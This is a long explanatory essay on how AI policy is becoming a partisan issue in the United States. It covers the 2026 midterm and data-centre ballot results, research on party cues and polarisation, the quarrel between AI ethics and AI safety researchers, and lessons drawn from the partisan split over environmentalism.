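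Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that voters approved 27 measures against data centres in November, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures supporting data centres, although seven of those were non-binding statements of support. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects.

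Ohio held 21 of the 41 US ballot votes on data centres. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, so these votes don't mean that 98% of American communities would refuse a data centre. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, residents collected signatures to challenge the financing of two projects that their council had approved. The measures also concerned land, water and electricity more than the dangers of frontier models, so a voter could oppose a local data centre and still want America to build the best AI.

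The effect on AI development could still be large. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. Local voters might therefore slow frontier AI more than any bill now before Congress, even if they have never heard of the Statement on Superintelligence.

### How much of the result was about AI?

Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Greg Casar said the revolt against data centres was one of the top issues of the election. Some evidence supported these claims. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centres and unseated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott.

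But Democrats did well almost everywhere. By two days after the election, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and taken at least 11 chambers, while Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. With a swing that broad, many Democrats would have won whatever they had said about AI.

The exit poll is inconclusive, because voters can call several issues major, and AI came last of 13 issues in the September poll that Bores's group sponsored. The Texas race is ambiguous too, because Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits, so by election day neither candidate was simply defending the data centre boom.

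The super PACs' results count against Public First's interpretation. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. We'd expect this if voters there were reacting to the party rather than to the candidates' views on AI regulation. Public First spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama's 2nd district, and he lost in November even though the district was redrawn to help his party. It did better in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost, but a Democrat might have won there anyway.

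A better test would compare similar districts. If Democrats who attacked data centres gained nine points on the previous election and those who ignored the subject gained eight, the issue would have added about one point. Until someone does that comparison, the midterms are weak evidence that AI moved votes between the parties. They also gave little support to Vorland's warning, since Democrats who attacked the industry won some of the year's biggest races.

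The swing doesn't explain the ballot measure results as easily, because people were voting directly on data centres rather than on candidates. These results are the best evidence from the election that voters dislike the build-out, though they can't show how many Republicans and how many Democrats voted for each limit.

### A split among leaders or among voters?

Saunders clarified his map in *AIPolitics 19* after the economist Arnold Kling objected to it. Kling thought AI mattered mainly to college-educated Democrats, who were adding it to the things they already opposed, and he saw no sign of voters regrouping around it. Saunders replied that they were both right, but about different people. He argued that AI has created a new division among donors, officials and campaigners that cuts across the parties and puts Hawley near Warren, while ordinary voters have so far absorbed the issue into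 their existing loyalties.

The first half of this fits the record well, since the fights between Bannon and Sacks, Cruz and Blackburn, and Bores and Leading the Future were all within a party. The second half is harder to judge, but it would explain why the parties' supporters differ much more about Trump's handling of AI than about whether AI needs rules.

Saunders expects AI to divide voters if either of two things happens. The first is a jump in unemployment of about two points that is widely blamed on AI, which he thinks would hit hardest among educated Democrats whose status depends on their degrees. The second is that anger about who pays for data centres keeps spreading. He thought this anger was strongest in rural, Republican areas, and gave the example of Festus, Missouri, where voters removed half the city council over a data centre. He says he will have been wrong about the new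 division if either happens and voters still haven't sorted themselves by their views on AI after an election or two.

Opposition to data centres has spread since Saunders wrote, but it may not remain a Republican cause. By October, Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to want limits on building data centres, and Hinojosa and Andrews had used the issue against Republican opponents. Rural protests reflect where companies want to build as much as which party's voters object. Saunders may therefore have been right that the issue could divide the public but wrong about which party would take it up.

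## Why do policy views turn into group loyalties?

Saunders thinks AI has divided politicians, donors and campaigners but not yet most voters. Such a division can spread in several ways, until people defend a policy because their side supports it. The best-tested explanation is that people copy leaders they trust.

### Copying trusted leaders

Few voters will compare the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's draft bill. Someone who usually agrees with their party can save the effort by finding out which bill the party supports. Political scientists call this kind of endorsement an elite cue.

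John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people pick up arguments from the news, reject those they recognise as the other side's, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely hear more arguments and are better at spotting which side they come from. So when leaders agree, the most attentive voters in both parties should agree with them most, and when leaders split, the most attentive voters should be furthest apart. American opinion on the Vietnam War fitted this pattern. In 1964, when most leaders in both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970 the leaders had split over the war, and attentive liberals and conservatives had split too.

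Surveys like these can't rule out that leaders and voters were reacting to the same news. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested the effect of party labels directly by giving American students a fake newspaper report about a welfare plan. In the first two experiments, a generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps and housing support. A harsh plan paid $250 and stopped after 18 months. Some reports also said which party's members of Congress supported the plan. The table shows average support in the second and third experiments, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

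| Students | Plan | No party named | Party named as supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans) |
| Liberals | Harsh | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats) |
| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans) |
| Conservatives | Harsh | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats) |

The labels reversed both groups' preferences. Liberals who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew little. Yet when Cohen asked students in the first experiment what had shaped their opinions, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of a typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25. A fourth experiment suggested that a party's support changes what people think a policy would do and which values it serves. A Republican whose party backs a job training programme might decide that it teaches useful skills rather than giving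 money away.

The experiments in the table had 54 and 31 students, whom Cohen chose for their strong political views, so the general public might respond less strongly. But Tappin and Hewitt (2021) count "perhaps hundreds" of experiments in which party cues influenced opinion, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. Outside America, *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Němčok, Wass and Vesa, found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted towards welfare reforms that their own parties had introduced.

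Party cues are weaker when people can see for themselves what a policy would do. In a study described by LSE (2019), Democrats backed whichever of a sales tax or an income tax their party supported, until they learned that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. In two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that policy information weakened party cues, while getting people to think harder did not. The information may not always have made people more independent, though. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) notes that some people might use policy details to guess what their social group would want.

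Elite cues ought to have a strong influence on views of AI regulation, because the subject is unfamiliar and most voters can't easily judge what a bill would do. The evidence so far is indirect. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the same February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in AI companies, unchanged from 2024, but the gap between the parties had grown from 1 point to 12. Trump's support for the industry may have caused this, but the survey can't separate his influence from that of other events in those two years.

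Republican voters have not simply adopted his view. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that more of them wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even if it meant giving up America's lead. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. The survey showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Of these voters, 44% agreed with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man", and 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. A follow-up that named the speakers to half the sample would show how much agreement depends on who is speaking.

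### From leaders to voters, over decades

Edward Carmines and James Stimson described a slower process in *Issue Evolution* (1989). Their main example is race. In the 1950s, civil rights had about as much support from Republicans in Congress as from Democrats, whose Southern members were mostly opposed. In 1964 the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, and his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, voted against it. Activists then moved towards the party that shared their views. Voters followed over many years, because they first had to notice that the parties now differed and care enough to change their loyalties.

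Most issues never become group loyalties, because the parties don't take clearly different sides or the public loses interest. Whether party leaders move before their supporters is also open to dispute. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) found that Democratic voters and state parties in the North had begun moving towards civil rights by the 1940s, under pressure from unions and Black voters. On that account, national leaders were partly catching up with their supporters.

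Carmines and Stimson had earlier distinguished "easy" issues, which people can respond to from the gut, from "hard" ones, which require technical knowledge. Licensing frontier models is a hard issue, so it may be less likely to change party loyalties than an easy one, such as a data centre nearby.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that Trump's December 2025 order on state laws had "clarified the ideological alignments around AI". If so, the order might be a turning point like 1964. But nobody can recognise such a turning point until voters have had years to respond, and Republicans were still fighting one another over AI laws in late 2026.

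### When knowledge widens the divide

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people often reason to protect their place in a group. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that voter friends. So it makes sense for each person to defend the group's view, even if everyone ends up worse off. If he is right, people who are good at reasoning should be especially good at defending their group's view.

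Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults for a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. Those who knew most about science were the most divided over the climate, with people who valued equality and collective action on one side and people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom on the other. As a group, they were not the most worried about it.

A later experiment gave people invented results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse, because 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, even though the number who improved was higher. People who were good with numbers usually saw this. But when the same figures described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns, these people were much more likely to get the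 right answer if it suited their politics.

Attempts to repeat the handgun result have had mixed success, and the result has another possible explanation. Someone who already has reasons to think gun bans work may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, even if they don't care what their friends think.

Kahan and others also studied attitudes to nanotechnology when most Americans knew little about it. People with different values held similar views of its risks until they read balanced information, and then their views diverged. Views on AI could divide in the same way, because values already predict attitudes towards it. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that individualism and egalitarianism were among the main influences. But that is a correlation, and people can hold values without defending a group. *Artificial Intelligence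 and Political Polarization*, an experiment that ran from August to November 2026, aimed to test the role of identity more directly. It randomly assigned participants to think about different parts of their identity, then asked them to divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

### Old quarrels in new bills

Views on AI policy can also follow existing political disputes. If campaigners describe AI regulation as red tape, or as a way to control big business, voters already know which side they are on. The commentator Anton Leicht writes in *Seductive Salience* that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Borwein and colleagues' survey of Americans and Canadians also suggests this, and Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, takes it to mean that AI will become part of existing political debates.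 However, Americans are still less divided over regulating AI than over regulating business in general, so this has happened only in part.

The most detailed evidence comes from American state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got 129 responses (about 2%) from 44 states. Of those who replied, 65% thought starting to regulate AI immediately was better than waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern.

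The legislators disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The parties also differed over some uses of AI. Half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving vehicles, the figures were 28% and 31%.

Legislators who answer an email about AI may be unusually interested in it. The sample also included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a party gap of 15 points. The large gaps, such as the one over policing, are more reliable than the apparent agreement.

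Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI laws passed in three states.

| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers to get applicants' consent before AI reviews their interview videos | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
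| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and state schools to stop buying facial recognition for a time | Republicans divided |

From these laws and the survey they identified four things that can trigger a partisan split:

1. **The definition of the problem.** Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that risk software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then argued that nobody could see how the software worked, dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias, and won every vote. In Illinois, Republican opposition appeared when the subject changed from consent to race.
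2. **The policy tool.** Both parties accepted rules about notice and consent. Reporting requirements divided them more, even without any penalties.
3. **The people who take part.** Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 Colorado bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The following year six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it.
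4. **The policy field.** A bill about policing brings up old arguments about policing. The facial recognition bill also covered schools, which made it harder to treat as another fight over criminal justice.

The fourth trigger lets campaigners choose the policy field in which to promote an idea. Political scientists call a policy field, with its usual experts, lobbyists and arguments, a subsystem. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the one where an idea will meet the least resistance. For example, a rule requiring companies to test chatbots could go into a bill on child safety, consumer protection or national security, and different legislators would object to each.

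The two Colorado laws suggest that a rule's strictness affects party division less than one might expect. A temporary ban on buying facial recognition is stricter than a duty to test and report, yet it divided the parties less. But the laws also differed in subject, witnesses and opponents, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. The study included only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that partisan fighting blocked.

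Agreement on a mild rule can also hide disagreement about the next one. A Republican may accept a consent rule because it implicitly approves AI in hiring, while a Democrat may accept it as a first step towards stricter rules. Jacobson and colleagues call this pseudo-consensus, and the argument in Illinois two years later is a plausible example.

### Jobs, funding and investment

People also take sides because they have something to gain or lose, though for ordinary voters this effect is usually smaller than one might expect. From the late 1970s, David Sears and other psychologists found that self-interest was a weak predictor of Americans' views on policies such as health insurance. It had more influence where the stakes were large and obvious. Smokers, for example, were much more hostile to cigarette taxes than other people were.

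Losing a job to AI would be a large and obvious personal harm. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model do the main task of their occupation. Watching it changed their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A personal threat can therefore affect opinions on AI policy, but the experiment doesn't show that threatened workers will form a political group.

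Leaders and the public also seem to expect different things from AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers, while the constituents were more likely to expect it to replace them. The gap remained after adjusting for the main differences in the makeup of the two groups. It should have been smaller if these constituents had been taking their view of AI from local politicians.

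Interests are a better guide to what organisations do. In Idaho, the trade association for companies that insure bail helped write the bill on risk software. Its members earn money when defendants have to pay for release, and the software could lead courts to free more people without payment. An industry threatened by AI had therefore persuaded a Republican legislature to regulate the technology. Jacobson and colleagues expect such alliances to become rarer as AI developers get better at lobbying, and the super PACs of 2026 suggest that developers have improved.

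Funding can strengthen a camp without changing anyone's mind. A foundation that pays for researchers, conferences and newsletters gives people who already agree with it more chances to meet and be heard. A link between a group's funding and its opinions is therefore weak evidence that the funding shaped those opinions.

### When political messages lower the temperature

Battiston and colleagues tested whether AI becomes more divisive when politicians talk about it, using 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement about AI and automation from an imaginary politician. The politician promised growth and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of job losses and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether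 they themselves would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
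| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements changed people's policy views in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act, and two made them less willing. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic one. Among people still willing to sign something, both statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition. The statements had the most effect on people who initially held the opposite view, which brought the two sides closer. The results were similar in all three countries.

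The study is much larger than Cohen's, but it doesn't contradict his results, because its imaginary politician had no party. Voters in a real campaign usually know whose side a speaker is on, and they often hear an opponent reply. The effects were also small, and the effect on policy views had disappeared a couple of months later, when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. Some groups became more polarised, including people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

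Battiston and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why parties had avoided making AI a major issue. But many Democrats campaigned on data centres two years later, so that explanation may already be out of date. The experiment still shows that talking about AI politically doesn't have to polarise people.

### Camps without parties

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published an experiment in which they split British schoolboys into two groups at random but told them the groups reflected their taste in paintings. When the boys shared out money among the others, many favoured their own group, and some gave it less than they could have so that it would stay further ahead of the other. Groups can form rivalries even when they have almost nothing to disagree about, and people who work on AI have much more to disagree about than those boys did.

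The open letter of March 2023 brought an existing quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers into public view. Many ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, thought the letter drew attention away from these harms and towards speculative ones. Safety researchers, who worry more about losing control of advanced systems, thought their critics were dismissing a serious danger without answering the arguments for it.

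*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects accusations that the AI ethics and AI safety communities have made against each other. Critics in AI ethics described the safety community as a wealthy, mostly white and male group with a corrupt ideology, and accused it of taking money and attention from people already suffering harm. Safety researchers complained of being insulted instead of answered with arguments, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Common terms also caused offence. "Near-term" makes one group sound short-sighted, and using "safety" only for extinction risk suggests that a wrongful arrest isn't a safety problem.

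The groups do disagree about substance. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while ethics researchers mostly consider this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to give great weight to future generations, and ethics researchers to people who are already disadvantaged. But both groups distrust technology companies' promises, and they support many of the same rules. A law that made developers test their models and publish the results could serve both.

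Bristow and colleagues argue that views on AI vary widely because people also disagree about open models, competition between countries, corporate power and other issues. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and two camps with fixed answers would cover only two of them. They warn that treating these stereotyped camps as real could make them real. As opinions line up, fewer people agree with each side on something and can explain one side's views to the other.

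In their paper, they argue from published disputes and don't measure how many researchers dislike the other side. But they considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had helped them. At the time, they thought the quarrel had not become entirely partisan, because people on both the left and the right took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

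### Which explanations have the best evidence?

These explanations can all be true at once. For example, an investor can fund a politician, who then gives voters a cue by connecting AI with an old quarrel. The order below reflects how well the evidence supports each one.

1. **Elite cues.** Researchers have changed party labels at random and watched opinions change, on many subjects. The evidence that this is happening with AI is mostly correlation.
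2. **Older quarrels.** The state laws show AI bills becoming more partisan when they touch on race or business regulation. These are case studies, so they can't isolate the cause.
3. **Material interest.** It explains a lot about companies and trade groups. There is experimental evidence that it affects workers' policy views, but not that it creates lasting loyalties.
4. **Issue evolution.** The historical record on race is long, but scholars disagree about who moved first. AI is too new to test the theory.
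5. **Identity-protective reasoning.** The experiments have had mixed results, and the evidence on AI is correlational.

Nearly all of this research explains why people agree with their own side, not why they come to dislike the other. The quarrel between ethics and safety researchers suggests that hostility can develop over AI, but these researchers belong to a small professional community and compete for the same funding and attention.

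### When is disagreement reasoned?

Members of a group may share experiences, values or sources of information that give them good reasons to agree, so a difference between groups doesn't prove tribalism. Following a cue can also be sensible. A voter who has no time to study AI and follows a party they trust on similar questions is acting much like a patient who follows a doctor's advice. This becomes a problem when the voter keeps following the party after learning that its policy would do something they oppose.

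Policy views can also lead to group loyalties. *Policy basis of group sentiments* examines how sharing a group's policy views affects people's liking for it. For example, someone might be persuaded by the arguments against superintelligence, join a campaign against it, and then come to like the other members. People may also resist their party on issues they care about. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found that party cues were less likely to change people's views on issues they considered important, particularly when the party took an unexpected position.

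It can be hard to tell loyalty from judgement. Ben, the imaginary voter who turned against licensing when Trump's officials took over, may have been following his party, but a careful voter with no party could have reacted to the new officials the same way. If Ben also rejected an independent regulator merely because Trump had proposed it, he would be acting out of loyalty.

In the 2023 forecasting project on AI risk, two groups understood each other's case after eight weeks of argument and still disagreed, which makes it a good example of reasoned disagreement. Most people's opinions are never examined so closely, but a useful warning sign of group loyalty is that opinions go together without a logical connection. For example, whether AI might escape human control has little to do with whether a data centre uses too much water. If people's answers to one question increasingly predict their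 answers to the other, group loyalty is a likely reason, though shared distrust of AI companies could produce the same pattern.

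## Can AI policy be kept from hardening along party lines?

Nobody has tested a way of keeping AI out of party politics. Most of the advice comes from the history of environmentalism, which lost much of its Republican support in the 1990s.

### How environmentalism became partisan

In 1990, over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, Democratic support stayed about the same while Republican support fell sharply. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Jeffrey Heninger (2024) argues that this split was not inevitable. His evidence comes from comparing American environmentalism with other issues, countries and decades, which he did for the research group AI Impacts.

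In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about 21 possible government priorities, and the parties differed most on protecting the environment, by 47 points. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived to limit climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in America as in any other country surveyed, and seven countries had no significant gap. One of the seven was South Korea, where party conflict in general is about as strong as in America.

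Conservative leaders once supported environmental treaties. Ronald Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously. Heninger attributes the end of this consensus to two alliances. Environmentalists and climate scientists grew close to Democrats in Congress, above all Al Gore, without finding a Republican ally of similar standing. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed a lobby in 1989 and found allies in conservative think tanks, which published doubts about climate science. Until about 1996 only one think tank published such doubts regularly, so Heninger believes environmentalists still had time to win over the others.

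They also lost two important fights. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, rather than on carbon, and kept adding exemptions for particular industries until the plan collapsed. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against joining any climate treaty that restricted rich countries but not developing ones. Gore helped negotiate such a treaty in Kyoto later that year, and Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the publicity campaign for Kyoto found no change in overall support, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

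AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* describes the results of partisanship over environmental policy. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. Since then, presidents have repeatedly reversed each other's environmental policies. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again in 2025. But the slowdown in lawmaking has other possible causes. By 1990 the main laws on air, water and waste already existed, and the parties were moving apart on many other subjects too.

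Heninger advises other movements to make allies in both parties and to keep seeking allies in both after one party starts to drift away. He also recommends avoiding badly designed bills that are likely to fail, staying out of unrelated causes, and working on local problems, where party lines matter less. He warns against relying too heavily on a single case.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written in the style of an academic conference referee's report, recommends rejecting that study. The reviewer found little evidence in it that environmentalists' choices caused the partisan split, and no detailed account of what they should have done instead. The reviewer suggests that a clash with fossil fuel companies may have been unavoidable once climate policy threatened their profits, and that without Al Gore, perhaps neither party would have taken climate change seriously.

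The international comparison fits the reviewer's theory fairly well. The seven countries without a significant gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and only Britain produces much oil or gas. Heninger has shown that environmentalism doesn't have to divide left from right, but not that American activists could have prevented that division.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

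AI companies are less likely than fossil fuel companies were to push one party into opposing all regulation, because they disagree with one another, whereas almost every fossil fuel company stood to lose from climate policy. In 2026, AI companies funded super PACs on both sides, each of which supported candidates from both parties. That could change if the companies settled their differences.

Environmental policy is also easier than AI policy to place on a single scale, from less protection to more. People hold at least five positions on AI policy, and some of them conflict even when both parties support them. A bipartisan law could tighten chip controls, override state laws or license frontier models, so someone who wants to keep AI bipartisan still has to decide which policy to support.

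Advocates of AI policy may also have fewer moderate politicians to recruit than climate advocates had, and less time to recruit them. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the parties on global warming took more than 20 years to grow from about 15 points to over 50. AI is changing much faster, and the parties are already further apart in general than they were in 1990.

The climate comparison fits treaties best. Senators rejected Kyoto's terms because the treaty would have restricted America but not countries such as China. A pause that stopped American developers while Chinese ones carried on would face the same objection. Voters in the two parties also already lean opposite ways on international coordination. Supporters of a ban therefore have a strong reason to seek China's agreement first.

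### Do surprising messengers help?

Heninger's advice to find allies in both parties assumes that it matters who makes an argument. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They expected political conversations to reduce hostility most when a speaker's opinion didn't match their party.

In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and explained their view. Each then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with an AI chatbot, which played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion separately and at random, which is hard to do with human speakers.

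Before and after the conversation, participants rated their warmth towards each party, the usual measure of affective polarisation. They also estimated how much each party's members would agree with their view. The table compares three of the groups with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in how much warmer people felt to their own party | Change in how far apart they thought the parties were on the issue |
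|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | −9.6 points |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | −4.6 points |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | No clear change |

People initially felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, so the largest effect reduced that difference by about 11%. The chatbot from the other side that agreed with people mainly made them like the other party more, while the one from their own side that disagreed mainly made them like their own party less. The effect of a chatbot from the other side that disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's opinion.

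Participants' own positions on the issue did not become noticeably more or less extreme. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. People who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still thought their party's members were further from their own view, but they no longer felt differently about the parties.

AI policy was not among the ten issues on the list, which included the economy, abortion, immigration and climate change, so a participant could have raised it only by choosing "Other". This limits what we can learn about AI from the experiment. A Republican who supports gun control is surprising because most people know where the parties stand on guns. Many voters don't yet expect either party to hold a particular view on licensing AI models, so a Republican who supports licensing may not surprise them.

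The results also suggest a drawback to recruiting dissenters. People least enjoyed talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, and among Republicans these conversations had no significant effect on hostility. A Republican who criticises AI companies might reassure Democrats more than they persuade other Republicans. Cohen's welfare experiments are more encouraging, because a party's endorsement changed people's policy views. But those endorsements came from a party's members of Congress, and a lone dissenter can't offer that level of support.

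### One cause or several?

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety organisations and their best-known members should not voice opinions on issues such as immigration or the Middle East. It accepts that laws on computing power and treaties are political, but calls these other opinions "hobby politics". The essay compares the movement to an astronomer who says an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about housing rules. People would start to doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The essay also recommends that safety organisations deliberately recruit champions on the left and the right.

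This takes little effort, and it probably prevents some needless quarrels. The evidence from environmentalism is weak, though. Green groups now support many left-wing causes, but the reviewer points out that Heninger's own report leaves unclear how far they did so when the split began. They may have taken up those causes because Republicans had already abandoned environmentalism.

The rule is also hard to apply to a broad coalition. A union may join because of jobs, and a church because of chatbots that talk to children. For a researcher who studies biased hiring software, discrimination is the main issue. A group that treats these concerns as distractions will find it harder to get help from the people who hold them.

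One reader of the essay thought the movement should join the left instead. The reader argued that people who worried about AI but distrusted the left went to work for AI companies and helped them race. A left-wing movement, the reader thought, would have taught them to distrust commercial motives. The author replied that much of the left doubts AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis are worried about it. Both descriptions are a little out of date, since the best-known bill to ban superintelligence now comes from Bernie Sanders.

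### Passing modest laws quietly

Members of Congress often cooperate on subjects that get little attention, because neither party gains much by blocking the other. The writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias call this "Secret Congress". Some AI safety supporters want to pass what they can this way before AI becomes a leading election issue. Subsystem shopping, described in the last section, is a related tactic.

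The FRONTIER Act shows what this can achieve and its limits. The bill began as part of its sponsors' June draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would also have overridden state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill in July. It had five original co-sponsors, including the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, who liked its focus on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

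But a bill that nobody is fighting over can also be easy to ignore. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, a bipartisan group publicly urged House leaders to act at once (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Lawmakers can avoid this problem by adding measures to a bill that Congress must pass, as they are trying to do with chip controls in the annual defence bill.

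It may also be too late to keep the issue quiet, since most Americans had heard about the call for a slowdown by September, and many of them voted on data centres in November. But cross-party work has continued in public. On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline for what they called "sweeping" AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

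### The Pro-Human Assembly

Other advocates want as much attention as possible, provided it comes from both sides. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a declaration of principles that the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026 with conservative media figures, unions, progressive groups and religious organisations. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026) lists the declaration's five themes, which include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable.

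On 15 September the institute brought Sanders and Steve Bannon to the same stage in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly, which several hundred people attended. Sanders told them that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He also called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", which was unlikely to win over Trump's supporters.

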